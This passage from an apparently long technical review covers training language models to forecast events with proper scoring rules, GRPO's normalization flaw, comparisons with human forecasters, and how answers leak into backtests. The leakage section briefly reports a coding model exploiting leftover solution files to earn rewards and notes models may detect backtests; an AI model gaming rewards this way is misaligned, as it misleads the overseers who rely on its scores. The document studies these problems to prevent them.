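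The formula above, used alone, gave better confidences but improved accuracy less. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of its samples. If the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, giving it with 10% confidence earns only 0.01 on average, hardly more than the 0 for "Unknown". The model therefore had little incentive to explore answers to hard questions.

They solved this by adding another point for a correct answer. The same 10% guess then earns 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still earns the most by stating its true confidence. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples, had the highest accuracy of the three, and matched the second model's score for confidence.

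They used this reward to train OpenForecaster-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on OpenForesight and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which they scored with the ordinary Brier score. In earlier trials, training only on questions with named answers did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with named answers.

The held-out test used 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster-8B had a better adapted Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 15 times as many parameters. It was also more accurate than the 235-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family, though several other large models were more accurate than it was. On 86 questions from FutureX, an outside test, it had the highest accuracy of the models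 compared. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. All of these competitors date from 2025, so the results are better evidence for the training method than for how the model would rank now.

Training made the model's forecasts only slightly more consistent with one another. Across ten logical checks on long-range questions, average violations fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another in the detailed results, much less than the 44% and 19% reported in the paper's main text. Results got worse on three of the ten checks by at least one measure, and on one of those three by both. The probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, were further from that total after training.

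OpenForesight contains no numerical answers, but proper scores exist for them. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score. The forecaster gives a whole distribution, such as the chance that inflation will be below 2%, below 3% and so on, and the score adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. If the forecaster gives a single number instead, the score is the distance between that number and the actual value.

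### One model trained with five scoring rules

All strictly proper rules have the same ideal answer, so in theory the choice between them should not matter. Turtel and colleagues tested whether this holds in practice in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, published in August 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five rules on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. Every run used the same learning rate and other settings, with 200 training steps and eight rollouts per question. They tested each model on 965 new questions, with five forecasts per question.

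The table also reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 means the forecasts can't tell the two apart. The last column gives the average length of an answer in tokens, the word fragments that a model generates.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
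| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |
| None (before training) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |

For comparison, always answering 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved yes, would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model improved on this by about 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by about 0.039, so training roughly doubled the advantage. Training with each of the five rules improved the Brier score by a statistically significant amount over the untrained model, though the evidence was weaker for Beta(8,8).

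The differences between the rules are much less certain. The main comparison trained one model per rule, and chance affects how each run turns out. Turtel and colleagues therefore repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. A seed is the starting number that determines the random choices in a run. The averages were:

| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
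|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log, three runs | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier, three runs | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

With repeat runs, the Brier-trained model's small lead in Brier score reversed, and its lead in AUC disappeared. The log reward's calibration advantage held up better, but one of its three runs had a calibration error of 0.063, worse than the best Brier run. The other rules had no repeat runs, and their ranking also depended on the testing method. With a single forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best Brier score. Beta(8,8) came last among the trained models however the researchers combined the forecasts.

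A more durable difference was in the kinds of error. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement into less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information (forecasts that track what will happen) and less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). In the three-seed comparison, Brier training gave more information, while log training gave less noise and less bias. This suggests using a Brier-trained model when averaging several forecasts, since averaging cancels much of the noise, and a log-trained model when acting on a single forecast. However, the division depends on the statistical model's assumptions, and the equal AUC averages are a reason for caution about Brier training's information advantage.

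### Why the same ideal answer trains different models

Properness determines which report earns the highest expected score, but a model in training rarely gives that report. The update compares imperfect rollouts with each other, and the rules differ in how much more they reward one imperfect forecast than another. This table shows how much more a rollout earns, when the event happens, for saying 10% instead of 1% and for saying 60% instead of 40%.

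| Rule | 10% instead of 1% | 60% instead of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.30 | 0.41 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Brier | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Spherical | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.00003 | 0.29 |

Each rule has its own scale, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for the same rule. Under the log score, the first improvement raises the reward more than five times as much as the second. Under the Brier score, the two raise it by about the same amount, and under Beta(8,8) the first raises it by practically nothing. With limited training, a model improves most where its rule gives the largest differences in reward.

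Beta(8,8) may have done worst because it gives almost no reward for getting low probabilities right. Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, so many of the good forecasts were low. The rule might work better on a set split more evenly between yes and no answers.

The scale of the rewards may also matter. Turtel and colleagues used a variant of GRPO, a method that reinforces the better rollouts on each question. Their variant omits GRPO's usual rescaling step, which can undo properness. Log rewards therefore stayed on a much larger scale than Brier rewards, though both were trained with the same learning rate. Tuning the learning rate for each rule could remove some of the apparent difference between them.

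## From score to changed model

A model trained with a proper scoring rule can still learn to exaggerate if the program that turns scores into updates counts some outcomes more heavily than others. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the method used in most of the forecasting work so far, has this flaw in its standard form, but the flaw is easy to remove.

### One update on the tariff question

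A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole rollout, which an update raises or lowers.

On the tariff question, the program starts with eight rollouts that end in forecasts from 5% to 40%. Each rollout's reward is the negative of its Brier score. The program subtracts the group's average reward, which leaves the rollout's advantage:

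A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

where r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts. It then moves the model's parameters in the direction

(A_1 ∇log π_1 + … + A_G ∇log π_G) / G

Here π_i is the probability of rollout i, and ∇log π_i is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, and a negative one lowers it. The table gives the advantages for the actual outcome, yes, and for the alternative, no.

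| Forecast | Advantage after a yes | Advantage after a no |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.209 | +0.041 |
| 8% | −0.153 | +0.037 |
| 10% | −0.117 | +0.033 |
| 12% | −0.081 | +0.029 |
| 15% | −0.029 | +0.021 |
| 20% | +0.053 | +0.003 |
| 30% | +0.203 | −0.047 |
| 40% | +0.333 | −0.117 |

A yes moves the model much further than a no, and honest forecasting depends on this asymmetry. If talks in this state produce a deal one time in ten, the model gets, on average, nine small pushes towards low forecasts for every large push towards high ones. Weighting the columns by these frequencies gives the 10% rollout the best average advantage, 0.018, compared with 0.016 for the 5% rollout and −0.072 for the 40% rollout.

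Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the average reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, that factor is 7/8. Subtracting the average also makes training less erratic. Brier rewards are never positive, so without the subtraction the program would push down the probability of almost every rollout, good or bad, and rely on differences in the size of the pushes.

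The method is also crude because it gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. A sound paragraph in the 5% rollout therefore becomes less probable along with the bad conclusion. Trainers rely on training over many questions to separate sound reasoning from bad conclusions.

### How dividing by the spread changes the target

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, which helps stabilize training. In forecasting, the division also removes the asymmetry.

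Take an event with a true probability of 80%, and suppose that half of the model's rollouts say 80% and half say 90%. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, each 0.015 from their average. If it doesn't, they are 0.64 and 0.81, each 0.085 from their average. On average, the advantage of saying 90% is

0.8 × 0.015 − 0.2 × 0.085 = −0.005

so training correctly moves the model away from 90%. The standard deviations are also 0.015 and 0.085. Dividing by them turns every advantage into +1 or −1, and the average becomes

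0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6

Training now moves the model towards 90%. With only two rollouts in a group, this happens on every question. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. If an event is more likely than not, the higher of two forecasts will usually get the higher reward, and it makes no difference how much lower its reward is when the event doesn't happen.

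Ye and colleagues worked out which probability the model is in effect learning to report. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k given the evidence, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of the rollouts' scores when k happens. The effective target for outcome k is

(q_k / σ_k) / (q_1 / σ_1 + … + q_K / σ_K)

where K is the number of possible outcomes. In the example, 0.8 / 0.015 is 53.3 and 0.2 / 0.085 is 2.4, so the effective target is 53.3 / 55.7, or about 96%. The tariff forecasts show the same effect at the low end. Their scores have a spread of 0.174 after a yes and 0.051 after a no, which turns a true probability of 10% into a target of about 3%.

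The formula assumes a large group and describes one update at a time. It also leaves out a tiny constant that the program adds to avoid dividing by zero. As the forecasts move, the target moves too. When the rollouts cluster closely around some forecast p, the formula simplifies, for both the Brier score and the log score, to

qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If q is 80% and the model honestly reports 80%, the target is 94%. Once the model reports 94%, the target rises to 98%. For any event more likely than not, the target stays above the current forecast until that forecast reaches 100%.

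Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, discovered this feedback loop for yes-or-no questions. They first tested it on a toy problem with 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of yes answers. For each category, a minimal model had to choose a whole-number percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, it answered 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when trained without the division.

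They then trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of gene-editing experiments. The model had to predict whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a particular cell trait. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed (67% and 68%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues show that with three or more possible answers, the distortion can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability from one answer to another. It always sharpens the forecast when the likelier answers have the smaller spreads. In their training runs, it sharpened forecasts under both Brier and log rewards. The model's top answers stayed about as accurate, but its probabilities got steadily worse.

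Most forecasting researchers now leave out the division. This makes training more sensitive to occasional extreme rewards, though the Brier score limits how extreme they can be.

### Gains from training

The distortion also appeared in a full training run. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, each with news headlines. Under standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with France's president. The model's reasoning described the chance as "almost zero", and its final answer was 0.000.

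Removing the division cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9% but exposed answers that switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke down into fragments. The researchers then deducted reward for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations. With these penalties and 100,000 additional machine-written questions, both problems became less common, though neither disappeared.

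Their best result came from a related method, ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. These are the Brier scores on 1,265 later Polymarket questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven samples combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

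The lead over o1, a much larger model, is statistically significant. Some of it may come from combining seven samples, since an earlier version that trained on a tenth of the questions and didn't combine samples scored 0.199. The market was still well ahead, but the model's forecasts seem to have contained information that the price didn't reflect. In a simulation of betting one share on every question, the model made $52, compared with $39 for o1.

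In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 questions written by a language model. They used four rollouts per question, a log-score reward and no division. On 293 human-written Metaculus questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters had a Brier score of 0.211. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion-parameter model improved its Brier score only to 0.239, so the training did more than average out noise.

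These are large gains, but from a low starting point. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693. The untrained model's log score was worse, at −0.721. A model like that can improve a great deal just by moving its forecasts closer to 50%.

Mantic started with a stronger forecaster. In its guest post for Thinking Machines, the company describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, with eight rollouts each. Research agents had already gathered and summarized the news for every question. The model describes several scenarios for when the event might next happen and gives each a weight. Software then uses the weighted scenarios to calculate the probability that the event happens before the deadline.

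Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8 out of 100, which is like raising the probability given to the actual outcome from 65% to 69% on every question. The trained model scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro and the other general models in the comparison. Without the prepared research and the scenario tool, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached the fully equipped version's starting score. Mantic removed both aids together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered more.

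The trained model also made different mistakes from the general models. The best combination of five forecasts that Mantic found contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used GRPO to train a very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to outperform Claude Sonnet 3.5. However, Levy measured how closely the forecasts matched market probabilities, which rewards agreeing with traders even when the traders are wrong.

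### Why trainers use each question once

A model can usefully attempt the same mathematics problem many times because it still has to find a way to the answer, whereas it can simply memorize the outcome of a yes-or-no event. On a second pass, the easiest way to raise the reward is to recall that the India question was a yes and answer 99%. The training scores then look excellent, but the model learns to give near-certain answers, which will make its forecasts on new questions worse.

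Turtel and colleagues made only a single pass through their training data in 2025 to avoid this overfitting. *Future-as-Label* used 160 batches of 32 questions, which equals the size of its training set, so it also made only one pass. The date order of the questions matters too, because the news supplied with a March question may report the answer to a February one.

Training on the same data repeatedly isn't always harmful. Bereket and Leskovec made 16 passes over their gene data, and without the division the model was still well calibrated on genes it had not seen in training. For world events, though, a single pass is the cautious choice, but it uses up questions quickly because the trainer discards each one after a handful of rollouts.

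### Training the search as well

Unlike Mantic's model, the one Afifi and colleagues trained, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, chose what to read. Training was a single pass through 2,113 Polymarket questions. For each question, the model had up to ten turns, in which it could search the web three times, open pages and retrieve financial data. Filters blocked anything published after the forecast date. The reward was one minus the Brier score. A rollout that gave no forecast received 0.55, less than the 0.75 that a forecast of 50% always receives.

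The untrained model gave a forecast 79% of the time, and the trained one almost always did. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the average number of search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The researchers think the model searched less because it became more disciplined about evidence. Part of the drop may also be because any attempt after the third was wasted, so training would discourage it.

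On 265 test questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.256. This gap is far too small to show which is better, because chance alone would shift the average difference by about 0.006 even if the two models' scores on a question typically differed by only 0.1. Three other models from Anthropic and Google scored 0.019 to 0.032 worse. But all of these scores are worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only questions with a market price between 10% and 90%, yet the market price scored 0.189. The trained model's real advantage is that it cost about 5% as much to run as Opus 4.5.

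One of the published transcripts shows how a forecast can score well despite bad research. The question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a forecast date of 11 June. The trained model searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign and reasoned about what he might do if elected. The filter blocked the pages the model tried to open. The model gave a probability of 20%, and no meeting took place, so its Brier score was 0.04, where 0 is perfect. In training, this rollout would have received a reward of 0.96 out of 1.

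Ye and colleagues used AlphaBet, their multi-date system, to train GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events with about four forecast dates each, or 3,965 tasks in all. On each date, the model searches an archive that ends on that day, reads articles, can run calculations, and gives a probability for every possible answer. Training compares each rollout only with others from the same date.

It is fair to score early and late forecasts against the same outcome, because a proper score rewards the best forecast that the evidence allowed at the time. A forecast of 20% in January and one of 90% in February can both be right. The model is trained on the same answer about four times, with different news each time, although single-pass training is meant to prevent such repetition. Since the test events came after the training period, memorized answers could not have produced the gains.

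On 230 test events, the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version adds up the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above.) A model trained on the same events with only one date each reached 0.668. Compared with that model, training on several dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the end, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The multi-date model also trained on almost four times as many distinct situations, so the gain may come as much from variety as from training on the same event at several dates.

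The model scored slightly worse, at 0.630, when it could carry a notebook from one date to the next. The researchers suggest that this is because the model receives a separate reward for each date, so it gets no credit for writing a note that improves a later forecast.

### Evidence missed and evidence misread

A forecaster that does its own searching can miss the important articles or draw the wrong conclusion from the ones it finds. Ye and colleagues prove that, on average, the forecaster's shortfall from the best possible score is the sum of these two errors.

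Suppose a model finds articles that support a probability of 30%, but misreads them and reports 10%. The full archive would have supported 20% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. Under the Brier score, the missing evidence adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the average loss and the misreading adds 0.2² = 0.04. Measured against the archive, the average loss is (0.1² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.05, the sum of the two.

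To find out which error training reduced, the researchers saved the articles the model found before and after training. They then gave each set to several models that could read the articles but not search for more. Lower scores are better.

| Reader | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
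| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Training improved the model's forecasting from evidence more than its search for evidence. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. The articles found after training added only 0.011 to 0.016, roughly a fifth of the total gain. They helped every model that read them, including models from other companies, so the trained model had become better at finding useful evidence in general.

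In the column without articles, the trained model was still 0.035 better, which suggests that more than half of its gain with articles didn't come from reading them better. It had probably learned better general habits, such as estimating how often similar events happen and making less confident forecasts.

The other studies also suggest that a model trained on outcome rewards first learns how confident to be and then, more slowly, what to look for. In the comparison of five scoring rules, for example, log-score training cut the calibration error by more than half but only slightly improved the AUC.

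A model improves at searching only if it searches during training. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the OpenForecaster recipe, which supplies a fixed set of passages. The resulting model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. Its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's on one test (0.765 against 0.731) and better on the other (0.583 against 0.612).

### AI and expert human forecasters

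All of these results come from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the field as of May, cautioned that most claims of human-level forecasting relied on questions that had already resolved, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results. Since then, live tests have shown the best AI systems to be about level with the best human forecasters.

Metaculus regularly matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie.

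| Round | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Parity is limited to the best systems, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

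AI agents are also doing better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. On 20 August 2026 a bot led the summer cup, and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, says they are close.

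ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

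This evidence is weaker than the Metaculus result because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026. Parts of the human record are also based on few questions. *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of the published data, notes that half of the superforecasters' overall score depends on just 57 resolved questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

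Models may also score well by copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument, but the concern is reasonable. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, all of them scored close to the market and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price worsened the leading general models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than training improved any score in that study.

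By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind the specialized ones. It is still unknown how well this carries over to less traditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

Outcome-based training explains only part of this progress. Mantic beat the Metaculus community's forecast in the fall 2025 cup before it had fine-tuned any model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. Metaculus, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, estimates that such additions are worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Mantic's experiment is still the clearest measure of what training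 itself adds, since the same model gained 7 points with the same research and tools.

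## How the answer leaks into training

A leaked answer makes a model look better than it is, and a leak during training also changes the model. If a rollout finds a page that reports the outcome, it gets a very high reward, and the update makes the model more likely to search that way and to give near-certain answers. Live questions have no such page, so what the model learned only makes it overconfident on them.

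Suppose the tariff rollout that ended in 5% had instead come across a report of the 2 February deal and answered 99%. Its advantage would be 0.58, compared with 0.22 for the 40% forecast, the best one made without the leak. The leak would also distort the signal for the other rollouts. The 20% forecast, which originally beat the group's average and became more probable, would fall below the average and become less probable.

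Rewards favor attempts that use leaked answers, and this has been measured in coding. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which the model could find finished solutions to some programming tasks in leftover files. On one set of tasks, it used them in 12% of all attempts but in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward.

### What the model already remembers

Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the material a model reads from leakage through what it memorized in its original training. A backtest relies on the knowledge cutoff to rule out memorized answers, but published cutoffs are not exact.

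Paleka and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The model gave October 2023 as its cutoff and replied that it knew of no 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers added a line to its instructions saying its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met on 15 November, a meeting officials did not announce until 8 November. This isn't conclusive, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible November visit, and the model may have guessed the date.

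Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, but the model may still have seen later information. Developers often collect people's ratings of a model's answers after the main training text, so the ratings can contain newer facts. A chatbot's standing instructions can also contain them. Claude.ai's instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

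The release date is a safer limit, since a model with fixed settings can't have memorized anything that happened after its release. Chandak and colleagues used it because the developer of their base model, Qwen3, published no cutoff. When they asked the Qwen3 models for their cutoff, the most common answers were October 2023 and June 2024. They trained on events up to the release in April 2025 and tested on events from May onwards.

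This protects the test but not the training. The training questions resolved between January 2024 and April 2025, so Qwen3's original training text may have included some of the answers. The models usually treated 2024 as the future, which suggests that they had learned little about it. But if a model had memorized an outcome, training rewarded it for recalling the answer.

Afifi and colleagues applied a stricter rule: all their forecast dates and outcomes, for training as well as testing, fall after their base model's release window. This left them with a training set about one twenty-fifth the size of OpenForesight. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. Paleka and colleagues note that this leaves fewer questions and shorter horizons, and that backtesting could become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously. *Hindcast*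 (2026) points out that a question that is safe for this year's models may have its answer in the training text of next year's.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Many backtests let the model search the web with the search engine's date filter set to the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They searched Google for pages from before each question opened, and a language model checked about 100 pages per question for information from after that date.

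A third of the pages contained some. For 71% of the questions, at least one page stated the outcome or strongly hinted at it, and for 41%, at least one page stated it outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

Several of their examples involve a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that was first published in 2017 but that its editors had updated with launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text didn't reveal the answer, but the page linked to a story about a launch in December 2023.

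Checking the date printed on a page doesn't reliably prevent leaks, because that date can be wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages and asked it to forecast 93 events from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with only pages that strongly hinted at or stated the answer. If a trainer had used these questions, almost all the extra reward for reading the pages would have come from leaks. The researchers chose questions that had at least one page stating the answer, so the effect on an average question would be smaller.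 The same model also graded the pages, and its grades matched human ones 76% of the time.

Older questions leak more, because editors have had longer to update the pages. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. But using recent questions isn't enough to prevent leaks. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 market questions in September 2026, while the questions were still open. They reran the same searches after the questions had settled, with date filters on. For up to 92% of the questions, the new results practically stated the outcome.

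A search engine can leak information even when every page it returns is old, because it ranks old pages by what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The second result explained how the Electoral College works, a topic linked to that date mainly because a crowd stormed the US Capitol during the electoral count on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan", limited to before December 2018, prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. For comparison, a search for "June 18" did not bring up the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that date in 1815. The researchers can't prove that later events shaped these rankings, but that is the most likely explanation. A model that searched for "wuhan" as of 2018 would get a hint that virology was about to matter there, and checking pages individually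 would not remove it.

### Questions that give away their own answers

If a question contains its answer, the model doesn't need to search. Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles and told the question-writing model not to reveal the answers. Even so, more than 40% of the questions that passed the validity check and selection contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a text search removed the rest.

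These giveaways probably explain why, in the comparison of filtered and unfiltered questions, the model trained on unfiltered ones got worse at forecasting. If the background to the question about Ukraine's prime minister had mentioned Yulia Svyrydenko's nomination, the easiest way to earn the reward would have been to copy her name and claim near-certainty. A model that learns this habit gives confident wrong answers when the background doesn't contain the answer.

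A text search can miss subtler clues. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren had generated from news reports. The model predated the events and was given no articles, yet it answered up to 80% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so the wording must have revealed a lot about the answers. On yes-or-no questions written by people, where guessing would give 50%, it scored only 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

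The mere fact that a question has resolved can also reveal its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a trainer used the question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was no. A question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

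Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset of Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. The model can use this clue only if it detects that it is in a backtest, but that may be easy. In one transcript that Afifi and colleagues published, the model writes a reminder to keep "outcome words" out of its searches so that it doesn't find information from after the forecast date.

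The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the trainer built the dataset. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues did this for their test set by requiring that each question's original closing date had passed. They also used OpenAI's o3 model to flag test questions whose news headlines contained later information. They describe neither step for the training questions, where a leak does more damage.

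### Market prices

A market price from before the forecast date is legitimate evidence that a human forecaster would look at. It still causes trouble in training because a model can get a high reward just by copying it. On Afifi and colleagues' 265 test questions, copying the price would have gotten an average reward of 0.811, while their trained model, which couldn't see the price, averaged 0.746 by doing its own research.

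Hiding the market price hurt the leading general models more than the trained and untrained Qwen models, whose Brier scores worsened by only about 0.04. The general models had relied more on the price, so showing it to some forecasters and not others could reverse their ranking. Afifi and colleagues therefore hid the price during training and blocked prediction-market sites, so that a model could earn a reward only through research and prior knowledge.

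Blocking those sites doesn't remove every trace of the crowd's opinion. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons in public since May 2023, so a later model could have learned their estimate from its original training text.

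### Earlier questions that reveal later ones

A trainer who shuffles the questions may ask the model who will win an election before asking who will win the primary. After training on the first question teaches the model who won the election, the model can infer who won the primary.

Training on questions in the order they resolve reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a question with a forecast date of 15 January asks about Indian exports at the end of April. The model reaches it after the tariff question, which resolved on 6 February, so it may already have learned about the trade deal. If so, it is in effect forecasting less than three months ahead instead of more than three. Paleka and colleagues warn that training in this order teaches a model to forecast over shorter horizons than intended.

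This leak seems small if the model sees each question only once. Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training in date order and in random order. Repeated passes are riskier because the model memorizes the outcomes.

### Frozen archives and filters

Trainers can avoid search engines by using an archive that nobody edits. Chandak and colleagues searched about a million articles from 60 outlets in the Common Crawl News collection, which stores a fixed snapshot of the news each month. They also used only articles published at least a month before the question resolved. The articles still raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models they tested. However, the cutoff meant that the trained model never learned to use news from the last few weeks before a question resolved, which is often the most informative.

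Ranking can still leak the answer when the archive is frozen. Chandak and colleagues selected passages with a model from the 2025 Qwen3 family, which may have learned associations that formed after the articles appeared. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking with older models or simple word counts, though both would find relevant articles less reliably.

An archive also limits what the model can find. *Hindcast* uses monthly snapshots of Reddit, and searching them helps only if Reddit users had already discussed whatever decided the event. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a choice between live tests, which have to wait for events, and fixed archives, which limit research to documents already collected. ForecastGym saves search results while the questions are open, so later edits and rankings can't affect them. However, the model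 can read only the results of searches that another model planned, so this method would not teach it how to search.

The alternative is to keep the live web and filter what comes back. Afifi and colleagues use three layers:

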